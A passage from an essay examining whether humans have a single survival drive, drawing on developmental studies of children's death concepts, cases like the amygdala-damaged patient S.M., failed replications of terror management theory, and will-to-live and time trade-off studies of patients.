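According to the psychologist Susan Carey, the biological conception takes so long because children must build a new theory of the body before they can understand death as the end of its working. Young children know a good deal about bodies but have no theory of how bodies stay alive. Zaitchik et al. (2014) report that young children, when asked what organs do, tend to give each one a single separate job, so that the heart is for beating. They don't see that the organs work together to sustain life. People with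 Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, have trouble acquiring this kind of biology and also do badly on standard tests of understanding death.

Children seem to grasp at least one part of the concept earlier. Barrett and Behne (2005), in *Children's understanding of death as the cessation of agency*, tested whether children know that the dead can't act. They showed 122 children aged 3 to 5 realistic models of people and animals and told stories about them. In one story, a tired woman lay down and slept. In others, a cook killed a chicken, a hunter shot a big cat, and a big cat killed a man walking in the woods. After each story, the children answered five questions about the person or animal, including whether it could move, be afraid or hurt them.

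Some of the children lived in Berlin, and the others were Shuar children from the Ecuadorian Amazon, who often see animals killed for food. In both groups, four-year-olds clearly distinguished death from sleep. Three-year-olds tended toward the right answers, but not by enough to rule out chance. The Shuar children did not do measurably better, despite their much greater experience of death.

Barrett and Behne think that natural selection favoured this understanding, but they prefer to call it "reliably developing" rather than innate, because a trait can depend on experience and still appear in every normal child. The results fit that description well, but they don't show that the mechanism is specific to death. Barrett and Behne admit that children may simply stop treating something as an agent once it gives no sign of being one. The death stories also ended with the statement that the character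 was dead, so some children may have relied on knowing the word "dead".

What interests me less than the age is the use — the mechanism that Barrett and Behne propose would mostly make children less afraid.

A child who sees that a snake is dead can stop watching it, and one who sees that a chicken is dead can eat it without fear of being pecked. Barrett and Behne add that understanding that death is inevitable may develop later, or not at all, if selection never favoured it.

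Slaughter and Griffiths (2016), in *Death Understanding and Fear of Death in Young Children*, interviewed 90 children aged 4 to 8 about their understanding and fear of death. Children with a more mature understanding were less afraid, even after controlling for age and general anxiety. If an inborn fear became attached to the concept of death as it formed, we would expect these children to be more afraid.

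This correlation has other possible explanations. Parents who talk calmly about death may make their children both better informed and less frightened. A child who thinks the dead lie awake underground also has more to fear than one who knows they feel nothing. An inborn fear might also exist but appear only after age eight, when children fully understand that they will die themselves. Still, a fear that depends on a concept children take years to form, and that shrinks as they form it, doesn't look much like the inborn fear of loud noises.

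### Death as other animals understand it

If other animals understand death, our ancestors may have done so for millions of years, which would have given selection much longer to link the concept to fear. Monsó (2019), in *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death*, warns that reacting to dead bodies isn't enough to show that an animal understands death. Ants carry their dead out of the nest in response to oleic acid, which dead ants give off. If researchers put the acid on a live ant, the others carry her out too, although she is moving. Rats will bury an anaesthetised rat, or a piece of wood, that smells of decay. These responses to sensory signals need no concept of death, and they are the kind that Turner thinks genes can build.

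Monsó proposes a minimal concept of death. An animal has it if she expects a certain kind of creature to do the things that living ones do, recognises that a particular one isn't doing them, and grasps that it never will again. She needn't know that all animals die, or that she will. Some monkeys that carry their dead infants hold them in one hand or in the mouth, a way they would never hold a live one. This may mean they know something has changed, but such observations are hard to interpret, and the obvious experiments, such as a proposal to play a dead infant's distress calls to its mother, are cruel.

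In *Death is common, so is understanding it*, Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró (2020) argue that the minimal concept of death is probably fairly widespread. An animal needs some intelligence, some experience of death and some emotional reason to pay attention to it, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of another. Large predators are good candidates because they kill so often. This is a prediction rather than a finding, and even if it is correct, it gives little support to the idea of an inborn fear of death. They hold that animals have to learn the concept and that it is unlikely to include their own inevitable death, and a predator may associate death with food.

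Ajit Varki argues that selection would have worked against any animal that learned it was bound to die, because the fear would have overwhelmed it. He assumes that the knowledge is terrifying, so his argument can't explain where the terror comes from. By about the age of ten, nearly all humans know that they will die, and most go on to lead ordinary lives and have children.

### Is a learned goal less terminal?

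Genes probably don't produce a fear of death, or a desire for survival as such, as directly as they produce a dislike of pain. If that is all Premise 3 means, it is fairly secure. But almost everyone may still acquire such a desire through inborn rewards, common experiences and a concept that nearly every child learns. A desire acquired this way might still be a terminal value.

A want can be terminal whatever its origin. A father, for example, wants his daughter to be happy for her own sake, although he learned to love her, with the help of inborn responses to babies' faces and cries. His genes could not contain a description of her, and he had no concept of her before he knew she was coming. By Turner's argument, no gene could connect his thoughts of her directly to his feelings. If people could not have terminal values about things they had to learn of, hardly anyone would have terminal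 values except for things like warmth and sweetness.

It could still matter how he learned it. Some of Turner's defenders think people are averse to death simply because they can see that it would take away everything else they want. Almost anyone would hate to have an arm turned into a balloon animal, and nobody supposes we evolved an aversion to that in particular. We work out what we could no longer do and dislike the result. An aversion to death that rests entirely on this kind of reasoning is instrumental, even if everyone has it, and it should disappear if the person's other wants do.

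An aversion that grows by association is different, because it may outlast the reasons for it. A child who comes to dread death because she connects it with pain or loss may still dread it after she has been promised a painless death and has nobody left to lose. Both kinds of aversion would be nearly universal, so we can't tell which kind people have from the fact that nearly everyone is averse to death. To find out, one would have to find people who have lost most of their other reasons to live and see whether they still want to live.

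## One survival instinct or many separate defences

Premise 4 is that people's wants for things correlated with survival conflict with one another and, in new conditions, stop promoting survival. The body's own alarms are the clearest examples. Each alarm responds to a particular sign of danger, so the one a person needs can fail to go off even when she very much wants to live.

### Breathing

The terrible feeling of suffocation comes mostly from a build-up of carbon dioxide rather than a lack of oxygen. Carbon dioxide makes the blood more acidic, sensors in the brainstem detect the acidity, and the urge to breathe grows. The body also has oxygen sensors in the arteries of the neck, but they do little until oxygen falls well below its normal level. Relying mainly on carbon dioxide worked well enough for our ancestors, because whatever stopped them breathing raised carbon dioxide and lowered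 oxygen at the same time.

Griez, Colasanti and colleagues gave 64 healthy volunteers two breaths of each of four gas mixtures containing between 0 and 35 per cent carbon dioxide (*Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity*, 2007). Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which mixture was which. The more carbon dioxide a mixture contained, the worse people felt, and the feeling matched the psychiatric definition of panic. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a laboratory study, so a belief that they were about to die is unlikely to have caused their panic.

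The psychiatrist Donald Klein proposed that carbon dioxide sets off an evolved suffocation monitor. As *Chronic immobilization stress occludes in vivo cortical activation in an animal model* notes, people with panic disorder react to small doses, whereas healthy people panic at high ones. If Klein is right, many panic attacks are false alarms, and there may have been little selection against them. Suppose a needless panic lowers an animal's fitness by 1 unit, and failing to react to real suffocation lowers it by 1,000. Panicking is then the better response whenever the chance of suffocation is above one in 1,000. An alarm that goes off when the chance is one in 500 will be wrong 499 times out of 500 but will still increase the animal's fitness on average.

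Panic can also do harm when the danger is real. A diver who feels she can't get enough air may pull out the mouthpiece that supplies it.

At high altitude the alarm can fail altogether. A pilot whose cabin loses pressure gets too little oxygen from the thin air, but she still breathes out carbon dioxide, so it doesn't build up and trigger the usual urge for air. The oxygen shortage also impairs her brain, as *Hypoxic Hypoxia and Brain Function in Military Aviation* explains, so she may not notice that anything is wrong. *Contributions of Hypoxia-Awareness Training to the Familiarization of Personal Symptoms* describes the October 1999 crash of a Learjet flying from Orlando to Dallas, which killed everyone aboard. Investigators named oxygen loss as a significant contributor.

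*Hypoxia awareness and symptom dynamics under aviation-related simulated exposure* reports that only a minority of untrained pilots reliably recognise the symptoms of hypoxia. Air forces therefore let pilots experience the symptoms under supervision, and recognition rates afterwards exceed 90 per cent in some studies. The skill fades, so NATO requires a refresher at least every five years. A pilot's wish to live can protect her from hypoxia only if she or someone else acted on it before the flight.

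### Pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who, while teething at six months, bit and injured her fingers without distress. At four she broke a bone in her foot. She showed no sign of pain and the foot was red, so doctors mistook the break for a skin infection, and nobody X-rayed it for weeks. By five she had stopped biting her fingers because adults had taught her and reasoned with her. She still didn't respond normally to painful events, but the sight of blood upset her, so she had at least one other warning of injury.

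Reasoning helped this girl with her fingers, but it can't prevent the many injuries that happen without anyone noticing. *Spectrum of neuropathic skeletal injuries in children* reports that children with the condition damage many joints and bones over their lives, typically through unnoticed minor knocks. These accumulated injuries help shorten the children's lives, according to *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl*.

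Young children may not understand the danger, but adults who do can suffer in the same way. The pain researchers Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall described a Canadian university student known as Miss C. She was intelligent and her father was a doctor, so she was almost certainly well informed. Her knees, hips and spine still deteriorated, apparently because she didn't shift her weight when standing or turn over enough in her sleep. She died of infections at 29.

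Someone who wants to live can decide to wear thick shoes and inspect her feet every evening, but she can't decide to turn over in bed twenty times a night. Discomfort makes most people turn over, whatever their goals. Even a person who puts survival first therefore relies on mechanisms that she didn't choose and mostly doesn't notice, which limits how far any mind can implement the goal. The same limit applies to other long-term goals, since a violinist also needs working joints.

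### Fear without an amygdala

The amygdala is a small structure on each side of the brain that helps people react to threats. A rare genetic disease destroyed both amygdalae in a woman known as S.M. The neuroscientist Justin Feinstein and colleagues took her to an exotic pet shop, where she held a snake and repeatedly asked to touch more dangerous ones, although she had always said she hated snakes. Haunted houses and horror films didn't frighten her either. A man once held a knife to her throat in a park, and she went back there the next day.

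In 2013 Feinstein and colleagues tested S.M. and identical twin sisters with the same kind of damage. Each woman inhaled air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide. The researchers had expected little fear, but all three women had panic attacks. S.M. gasped, waved at the mask and asked for help. Only three of 12 people without brain damage panicked in the same test.

One clear case of panic is enough to refute the idea that nobody can feel fear without an amygdala, and here there were three. The comparison between the groups is much less secure. If the brain damage made no difference, and six of the 15 people were going to panic anyway, the chance that all three patients would be among those six is

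(6/15) × (5/14) × (4/13) ≈ 0.044

or about one in 23. *Subregional Shape Alterations in the Amygdala in Patients with Panic Disorder* takes the higher rate to suggest that a healthy amygdala may hold panic back. That may be so, but three patients, two of them twins, aren't many to base it on.

These women lost their fear of external dangers but kept their fear of suffocation. If one general survival mechanism produced both fears, we would expect damage to weaken them together. A single mechanism could still be responsible if the damage only cut off the information it normally receives from the eyes and ears. In that case, S.M. stayed calm because the danger never registered properly. But she could recognise a snake and explain what was wrong with touching it, so even if something failed to register, she still knew that snakes can be dangerous.

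### LeDoux's survival circuits

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who spent much of his career studying how the amygdala responds to danger, used to call the circuitry involved a "fear system". As *Understanding Emotions* recounts, he later decided this was a mistake, because "fear" should refer only to the conscious feeling. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, LeDoux (2022) argues that humans inherited a defensive survival circuit from other mammals. It detects a threat, starts a reaction such as freezing, and adjusts the body to support it. The feeling of fear comes from separate circuits in the cortex that people also use for thinking.

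In 2012 LeDoux distinguished survival circuits for defence, feeding, fluid balance, body temperature and reproduction. The label "survival circuit" is a little misleading, since the circuits for reproduction may do nothing to keep the animal alive. The circuits are not small parts of a will to live, either. LeDoux thinks that detecting and responding to danger may be older than nervous systems, perhaps as old as life, and a bacterium that swims away from a poison presumably doesn't want anything.

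His account fits S.M. fairly well. Sights and sounds could no longer trigger her defensive reactions, but carbon dioxide could still disturb her body by another route, and her cortex could still produce fear. Jaak Panksepp disagreed with him about feelings, arguing that the older circuits beneath the cortex produce emotions themselves. But Panksepp also thought there were several such circuits, so on either view the brain has no single organ for staying alive.

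A person with many separate defences may still have a general wish to live. Someone who wants to keep a household safe may install a smoke alarm, a carbon monoxide detector and a door lock, each of which protects against only some dangers. But the owner chose those devices for that purpose, whereas nobody chose the amygdala. If a person has one aim that covers all her defences, we have to look for it in her thinking. LeDoux's own theory leaves room for such an aim. If the cortex uses concepts to help produce fear, a person who has learned the concept of death can be afraid of death.

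### From the wish to live to the terror of death

Terror management theory assumes a general motive to stay alive. According to Landau and colleagues, the desire to live conflicts with the knowledge that death is certain, which can cause severe anxiety. People keep the anxiety down by believing in a cultural worldview, which gives life meaning, and by maintaining self-esteem, the sense of living up to the worldview's standards. Some worldviews promise an afterlife, while others offer symbolic survival through children, a nation or a body of work.

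Buss asked why knowledge of death should produce anxiety, when it could just as well have made people plan their lives carefully or set off "a surge of hedonic sexual promiscuity". If human fears evolved as responses to snakes, heights and strangers, someone needs to explain how an abstract fact about the future triggers them. He also objected that a mechanism that only relieves a feeling doesn't help a person find food or fend off a predator. Even if reducing the terror was necessary, he thought selection could surely have produced something simpler than self-esteem, group loyalty and half a dozen other burdensome mechanisms.

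In a related argument from 2005, quoted in part by Cognition and Culture, Navarrete and Fessler wrote that anxiety normally directs an animal's attention to a problem and gets it to act. They would find it "quite astonishing" if selection had produced an anxiety that paralysed people until they performed "mental gymnastics" to relieve it. They added that religion often causes as much anxiety as it relieves. For example, a strict Calvinist believes that most of humanity will suffer for ever, and can never be certain he won't be among them.

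Lee Kirkpatrick, an evolutionary psychologist who wrote a longer critique with Navarrete in 2006, doubts that the terror could ever have arisen. He told Parry (2015), in *Death Denial*, that if self-awareness had brought a debilitating fear of death, selection would have eliminated the mutations behind self-awareness before anyone could invent a remedy. Solomon, Greenberg and Pyszczynski argue instead that the knowledge of death was a by-product of a very useful intelligence, and that the groups that made up the most compelling stories about another world coped best and passed on their genes.

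Kirkpatrick's objection is strong if the terror first disabled people and only later met its cure. It is weaker if knowledge of death and the stories that eased the terror developed together over many generations, or if intelligence was so useful that people who had it did better despite occasional terror. But the milder the terror was, the less reason there is to think that people needed religion, art and self-esteem to control it.

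### How the theory's defenders replied

Landau and colleagues denied that any of this put them at odds with modern biology. Besides making the argument about language and sociability, they argued that Navarrete and Fessler's criticism also applied to Navarrete and Fessler's own explanation, that people under threat show loyalty to their group because they may soon need allies. They pointed out that this explanation requires a mechanism that responds to a wide range of threats with an even wider range of judgements. A general mechanism for keeping allies therefore seems open to the same objection as a general mechanism for staying alive, that it is too vague to evolve.

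That is a good point against the rival theory, but it doesn't show whether either mechanism exists. Navarrete and Fessler could also answer that joining forces with others is a specific action that helps against many dangers, whereas an animal couldn't work out what to do next from the goal of staying alive.

Other defenders seem untroubled by the salmon example. Vail, Kosloff and colleagues (2012) wrote that humans are oriented toward "self-preservation and reproduction", much like "bear-avoiding salmon". On this version, an animal needn't have a single survival instinct. It has many adaptations, most of which happen to keep it alive for a while, and humans also know that all of theirs will one day fail.

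This is probably the best form of the theory, and it is compatible with what LeDoux says about circuits. But it leaves out a step, because many separate defences don't add up to one desire to live, just as disliking rain, wind and snow doesn't add up to a desire for a stable climate. A person may still develop a general wish to live, and perhaps a terror of death, through reasoning and experience, but an opponent who accepts only the cautious form of premise 3 need not deny this.

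### The standard experiment

When the theory's founders first tried to publish it, an editor told them that nobody would take their ideas seriously without evidence. They designed an experiment that hundreds of others have since imitated. Some participants answer two questions, about the emotions that the thought of their own death arouses and about what will happen to them physically when they die. The rest answer similar questions about something else, such as watching television or dental pain. Everyone then does an unrelated task for a few minutes, often a questionnaire about mood. Finally, they judge a person who upholds or attacks something they believe in. If worldviews protect people from the fear of death, those who have just thought about death should defend theirs more strongly.

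In the first such study, 22 municipal judges in Tucson, Arizona, set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had been reminded of death set an average of $455, while the others set an average of $50, the usual amount. In a follow-up, the reminder made only participants who morally disapproved of prostitution harsher, so it hadn't simply put everyone in a bad temper. In another early study, Christians rated a Christian and a Jew alike without the reminder, but those who had thought about death liked the Christian more and the Jew less.

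People in these experiments who have just described their own death usually report no more anxiety than anyone else. Landau and colleagues explain that the defences act early and prevent anxiety that would otherwise occur. To test this, researchers gave some participants a dummy pill and told them it would block anxiety. These people did not defend their worldview after a reminder of death, whereas people who believed that the same pill improved memory did. This shows only that people who expect to feel calm behave differently, which they might do whatever the source of their unease. *What's Death Got to Do With It?* (Hart, 2019), a review of the rival theories, cites later work in which people did report more fear after thinking about death than after thinking about a neutral topic.

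A medical scare of Pyszczynski's led to a change in the theory. A doctor told him that a lump on his neck, later found to be a harmless cyst, might be cancer. By his theory he should have clung to his self-esteem and his culture, but he thought about finding the best specialist. At around the same time, a German psychologist, Randolph Ochsmann, failed to reproduce the early findings with much more dramatic reminders of death, then succeeded with milder ones. The theory's founders concluded that people respond to conscious thoughts of death in sensible ways, by avoiding the danger or telling themselves it is remote, and defend their worldview only once those thoughts have moved to the edge of awareness.

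This revision implies that the fear of death can lead people to endanger themselves. Landau and colleagues describe research in which people planned to exercise more and protect their skin better immediately after a reminder of death. After a delay, people whose self-esteem depended on having a tan planned to use less protection. Other researchers found that a reminder made people who prided themselves on their driving take more risks at the wheel. If these results are sound, a want that began with survival can lead people to do things that will kill them sooner.

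Pyszczynski's search for a specialist looks like ordinary evidence that he wanted to live. We can learn little from the experiments about reactions like his, because most measure what people do after they have stopped thinking about death.

### Does it have to be death?

It was important to the theory's founders to show that only thoughts of death produce these effects. They compared death with dental pain, failing an exam, paralysis and social exclusion, and reported that none of the others produced them. But Hart argues that this result contradicts the theory. Self-esteem is supposed to hold back thoughts of death. Failing an exam threatens self-esteem, so by the theory's own reasoning it should let those thoughts through and lead people to defend their worldview.

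Other researchers did find effects without mentioning death. People defended their beliefs after thinking about uncertainty in their lives, and rated outsiders more harshly after failing at a task. Fessler told Parry that people become more hostile to foreigners when they imagine needing help to build a house. He compared terror management theory to a theory that only matches cause fire. By 2006 researchers had published several rival explanations based on uncertainty, loss of meaning, insecure relationships or the need for allies.

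Any of these explanations would weaken the link between the experiments and a drive to survive. If a person waves her flag because she feels uncertain, and death is only one of the things that make her uncertain, her flag-waving is not evidence that she wants to stay alive more than anything else.

### Attempts to repeat the findings

In 2010 Burke, Martens and Faucher combined 277 of these experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They found an average correlation of 0.35 between reminders of death and the defences the theory predicts. This is equivalent to a difference of roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation, a large effect by the standards of social psychology. They concluded that death was "a qualitatively unique threat". For some years this looked like strong support for the theory, but a meta-analysis of published studies will exaggerate an effect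 if researchers publish their successes and not their failures.

In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues avoided that problem by fixing their methods in advance and reporting the results whatever they were. More than 2,000 people in 21 laboratories took part in their repeat of a classic 1994 study, in which Americans read one essay praising the United States and one criticising it. Some laboratories had advice from the original researchers and others did not. On average, a reminder of death increased people's preference for the patriotic author by 0.07 of a standard deviation, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. So the effect may be zero, and if it exists it is probably a small fraction of the 2010 figure.

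The difference matters for how to read the older studies. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, an experiment needs about

n = 16/d²

people in each group. With d at 0.75, 28 people per group are enough. With d at 0.07, it takes nearly 3,300. The early experiments were of a sensible size if the effect was as large as their authors believed. If it is as small as the newer estimate, they could hardly ever have detected it, and most of their positive results must have come from luck or from flexible analysis.

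Pyszczynski and two colleagues objected that several laboratories had recruited fewer people than the plan required, and that an effect did appear in the laboratories that kept to the plan and followed the original researchers' advice. Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, therefore reanalysed the data under different rules about which laboratories to include and different starting assumptions about the size of the effect. Most of the analyses gave evidence against any effect. The estimates ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 depending on the rules, but none was close to the 2010 result.

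Other replication attempts have also failed. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two experiments, one with 101 people in a Norwegian laboratory and one with 784 Americans, neither of which found the usual effect on patriotism. *Not so terrifying after all?* reports further failures. Essays about America may no longer stir students as they did in 1994, or online participants may not think very hard about their deaths. These explanations would be more convincing if someone had produced a large, preregistered success under better conditions.

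Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, examined a more refined version of the hypothesis, that a reminder of death makes people follow whatever norm is on their minds. The reminder would make someone who has just been thinking about helping more generous, and someone who has been thinking about punishment harsher. The 64 published effects averaged 0.34 standard deviations, but estimates corrected for publication bias and flexible analysis ranged from −0.36 to 0.15. Brian Burke, who had led the favourable 2010 meta-analysis, was a co-author.

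The largest review is more mixed. A preregistered analysis of 860 published studies, *Managing the terror of publication bias*, examined the distribution of their statistically significant results. If there is no real effect, a p-value of 0.04 is as likely as one of 0.01. If there is a real effect, very low values should be more common. The analysis suggested that at least some of the studies had found a real effect. That doesn't establish the classic finding, because a collection of 860 experiments on many different outcomes can pass this test even if a large share of them are worthless. When Chen, Benjamin and colleagues published their full review in 2025, Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) described it as a possible "nail in the coffin" for the theory.

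One part of the theory has better support. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife et al., 2025) tested 3,447 people in 22 laboratories across 11 countries and found that a reminder of death brings other thoughts of death to mind. Researchers often measure this with unfinished words, such as COFF_ _, which can be completed as "coffee" or "coffin". It would have been surprising if writing about one's death had no such effect. The study didn't test whether these thoughts make anyone defend a worldview, which is the claim in doubt.

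### A failed experiment and a wish to live

Even if all these experiments had replicated, they would not have established a general survival motive. The researchers assumed the motive and then tested what people do when reminded that they will die. Navarrete and Fessler could accept all the results and explain them by the need for allies.

The failures don't rule out a survival motive either. Someone may want to live more than anything else, yet spend five minutes writing about her death and feel no different about the flag. She might resolve to see a doctor instead, as Pyszczynski did. The failures do undermine the much bigger claim that a hidden terror of death lies behind patriotism, prejudice and self-esteem. People who hoped to show that survival is the single source of human wants have lost their largest body of evidence, but the claim that survival is the strongest of several wants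 never depended on it.

The bodily alarms are better evidence about the machinery because they fail in such specific ways. Their failures show that no inborn mechanism protects life as a whole. They also suggest looking for a general motive in what people do to protect themselves when no alarm is sounding. A pilot puts on an oxygen mask although she feels fine. A man who can't feel pain checks his feet for cuts every night. A couple buy a detector for carbon monoxide, which they can't smell. Neither a fear of snakes or heights nor the urge to breathe explains these precautions. These people are acting on the thought that they could die, but the couple may have bought the detector because their children sleep upstairs, and the pilot may be thinking of her passengers.

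## The will to live, as reported and as shown in choices

A couple who buy a carbon monoxide detector probably want to live, but detectors are cheap, so the purchase doesn't show how much they want it. Better evidence comes from people for whom staying alive means giving something up or enduring something hard. Doctors have asked dying patients, day after day, how strongly they want to go on. Economists have asked people how many years of life they would give up for better health, and have calculated how much extra pay people accept for a dangerous job. Pollsters have asked who would like to live to 120. If survival is someone's highest goal, her wish to live should be fairly steady and should usually prevail when it conflicts with her other wants.

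### Ratings from dying patients

Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999), in *Will to live in the terminally ill*, asked cancer patients in palliative care to mark their will to live on a 100 mm line twice a day throughout their hospital stay. Of 585 patients admitted, 168 were well enough and willing to take part. Their ratings usually changed little, with a median change under 10 mm whether the ratings were 12 hours or 30 days apart. But each patient's largest change averaged 33 mm over 12 hours, 36 mm over 24 hours, 49 mm over a week and 68 mm over 30 days.

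We'd expect some of this just from picking out the largest change. Suppose a patient's will to live never changes, but she puts her mark in a slightly different place each time, so that half of her marks are more than 9 mm from the one 12 hours earlier. Over three weeks there will be about 40 of these differences, and the largest will typically be a little over 30 mm by chance. So the 12-hour figure could be mostly noise. The figures for a week and a month are harder to dismiss, because random marks don't drift further apart with time, so some of these people really did want to live much more in one week than in another.

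Depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and a patient's general sense of well-being were the main predictors of the will-to-live ratings, and their relative importance changed as death approached. Patients who struggled to breathe tended to want to live less, even though the urge to breathe keeps people alive.

Chochinov and Tataryn later sorted 168 patients by how ratings of their will to live changed over time, as Psychiatric News reported in 2002. In *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases* (2025), Julião, Antunes and colleagues did the same with hospital patients in Portugal and Spain. They recruited 107 people, most with cancer, and asked each for one rating a day over 30 days.

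| Course of the will to live | Canada, 2002 | Portugal and Spain, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High throughout | 58% | 54% |
| Moderate throughout | 11% | 17% |
| Low throughout | 3% | 4% |
| Fell | 18% | 22% |
| Rose | 10% | 3% |

More than half of the patients in each study kept a strong will to live while dying, which is good evidence that the wish can be very robust. It is weaker evidence that the wish is steady, at least in the newer study, because Julião and colleagues classified each patient by a straight line fitted to their ratings. Someone whose ratings swung between extremes every few days could still have a flat line. Both samples also exclude people who were too ill to fill in a form.

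In the Iberian study, the correlation between a patient's total symptoms and a weaker will to live was 0.57, so symptoms account for roughly a third of the variation in the will to live. The Hospitalist's *Sense of Dignity Drives Will to Live Among Terminally Ill Patients* describes a study of 189 patients with end-stage cancer, in which the will to live was also associated with hopelessness, sense of dignity and the feeling of being a burden to others.

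### A steady wish under pressure?

These swings needn't mean that the wish itself comes and goes. Write R for a patient's rating, W for her wish to live and S for the pull of her symptoms in the other direction:

R = W − S

If W stays at 90 while a bad night raises S from 5 to 45, her rating drops from 85 to 45, then recovers when a nurse controls the pain. The Canadian data contain a hint of this. The patients whose will to live rose had arrived with the worst nausea, and Chochinov suggested that relieving nausea might help people recover their will to live. But there were only 16 such patients, and the study did not assign relief at random.

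If this account is right, the wish to live is stable but nausea or fear can outweigh it, which counts against its having absolute priority. If the wish itself, W, falls, the goal also fails the test of stable implementation, at least for a while. A patient marks only one line, so we can't tell from her ratings which of these happened. Depression is even harder to place, because it may stop a person from seeing what she has to look forward to rather than weigh against her wish to live.

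Ruedin, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *I live my own life*, asked 119 residents of Swiss nursing homes, whose average age was 88, about their will to live and their wish to die separately. On scales from 0 to 10, the will to live averaged 7.0 and the wish to die 3.3. Residents with a stronger will to live generally had a weaker wish to die (correlation −0.58), but 11 of 117 scored at least 4 on both. A 76-year-old woman said her wish to die was stronger when she wasn't thinking about her son.

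Another resident, aged 89, said she had never wanted to die, even when she had tuberculosis at 20. She also said she wanted to die when things were really bad, and to live when things were good, "like today". Perhaps she meant that the wish to die had never lasted. Either way, a single sentence from anyone, including Bryan Johnson, may not be a reliable guide to what that person wants most.

### Does the wish follow reproductive prospects?

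The psychologist Denys de Catanzaro proposed that the motive for self-preservation is strongest in people who can still have children or help their relatives to reproduce, and weakens as those prospects decline. If so, the wish to live would roughly follow the force of selection. His surveys, published in 1995, covered the general public and several groups at higher risk of suicide. People who felt they were a burden to their families, or who had little success in intimate relationships, reported more suicidal thoughts.

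His proposal remains contested, and the surveys can't establish it because they are correlational. Depression could produce the whole pattern, since it makes people withdraw from partners and feel like a burden even when their families would strongly disagree. Loneliness, illness and unemployment could have much the same effect. None of these explanations requires a mechanism that tracks reproductive prospects.

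The newer studies don't fit the proposal very well either. The Swiss residents were past having children and needed two and a half hours of care a day, yet most of them wanted to live. In the Iberian study, patients in their twenties and thirties reported a weaker will to live than older patients, though this may not mean much because so few people that young take part in palliative studies. Suicidal thoughts also often pass, and treatment and support can help. A temporary state in someone who otherwise wants to live explains this better than a lasting loss of reproductive prospects.

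### Trading years for health

Ratings have no cost, since a patient can put her mark anywhere she likes. Health economists use a task in which people have to give something up. In the time trade-off, an interviewer describes a condition and asks how many years in good health would be just as good as ten years in that condition, with death following in both cases. Stalmeier and Roudijk (2024), in *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?*, give the example of someone who finds seven healthy years as good as ten years in a wheelchair. The value of life in a wheelchair is then

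7 / 10 = 0.7

on a scale where good health is 1 and being dead is 0.

A person who gave survival absolute priority would refuse to give up even a day, so every condition would score 1. A person whose other wants all came from the want to survive would answer the same way. Her answer of seven years fits neither description, but it is compatible with survival having the most weight, since she keeps most of her years.

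Some people do refuse to trade years of life for better health. Stalmeier and Roudijk cite a study in which those who most wanted to stay alive "at all costs" were reluctant to give up any years. *A new method for valuing health* reports a different task, in which 76 people chose between dying now and living for ten years in various poor conditions. Eighteen never chose to die, and 14 of those, nearly one in five of all participants, couldn't think of any health problem that would change their minds. This doesn't prove that survival has absolute priority for them, because someone can prefer any life to immediate death and still give up a year of old age for better health.

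Real patients face a version of this choice when they plan their care. In *Measuring patients’ medical treatment preferences in advance care planning*, 23.4 per cent wanted treatment aimed at living as long as possible, despite a higher risk of major health problems. The other 76.6 per cent preferred care that was more likely to shorten their lives but would not cause major health problems.

For *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states* (2026), Peasgood, Carlton and colleagues interviewed 21 Australian adults while they worked through such choices. All of them gave up years of life in at least some tasks. Those who chose to keep years talked about time with people they loved, hope for a medical breakthrough, or a belief that life has value in itself. Only the last reason sounds like a wish to survive for its own sake.

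Parents, married people and people in work also tend to give up fewer years in most of the studies that Stalmeier and Roudijk collected. Stalmeier and Roudijk use terror management theory to argue that such people have higher self-esteem, which strengthens their defences against thoughts of death and so makes them more attached to long life. The theory's main experiments have replicated badly, so I'd look first at the simpler idea that parents want to see their children grow up. Stalmeier and Roudijk fairly reply that if parents had given up more years, someone would have said that parents didn't want to burden their children.

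### Maximal endurable time

Almost half of the people Peasgood and colleagues interviewed would rather live in a very poor condition for a short time than die at once, but would not accept living in it for a long time. Economists call the point beyond which extra time makes things worse the "maximal endurable time". In these interviews it ranged from three months to two years.

A man who prefers six months in severe pain to immediate death, and also prefers six months to a year, contradicts himself only if every month is worth the same amount v to him. In that case, his refusal to die now makes v positive, while his refusal of the longer period makes it negative. But the months may differ in value. He may want time to say goodbye, or he may be able to bear the pain only because it will end soon. Several of the Australians wanted their last weeks to say farewell, put their affairs in order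 and pass on computer passwords. Stalmeier, Lamers and colleagues (2007), in *On the assessment of preferences for health and duration*, likewise found that the value of moderate and severe conditions declined as they lasted longer.

So this man ranks his options consistently, but survival doesn't determine the order. Someone who gave survival absolute priority would always choose a year over six months.

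### Conditions worse than dead

*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) describes time trade-off interviews with a representative sample of 1,200 British adults. The EQ-5D-5L is a short questionnaire that uses five levels of severity to rate mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. The worst possible combination scores −0.567, according to *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026). The body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service has used this scale in its standard analyses since August 2026.

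A negative score needs a different question, because nobody can give up more than all of the ten years. Interviewers put ten healthy years in front of the ten bad ones, and ask how many healthy years alone, x, would be just as good as all twenty. The score is

(x − 10) / 10

and −0.567 corresponds to an x of about 4.3. Someone who answers like this would give up the ten bad years and another 5.7 healthy ones as well, just to avoid the bad ones. That is very far from absolute priority.

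Cheng and colleagues calculate that 1.2 per cent of English adults have a score below zero, but this doesn't show that people in such conditions want to die. These adults reported only their symptoms, in an ordinary household survey, and the scores come from how the wider public imagines their health.

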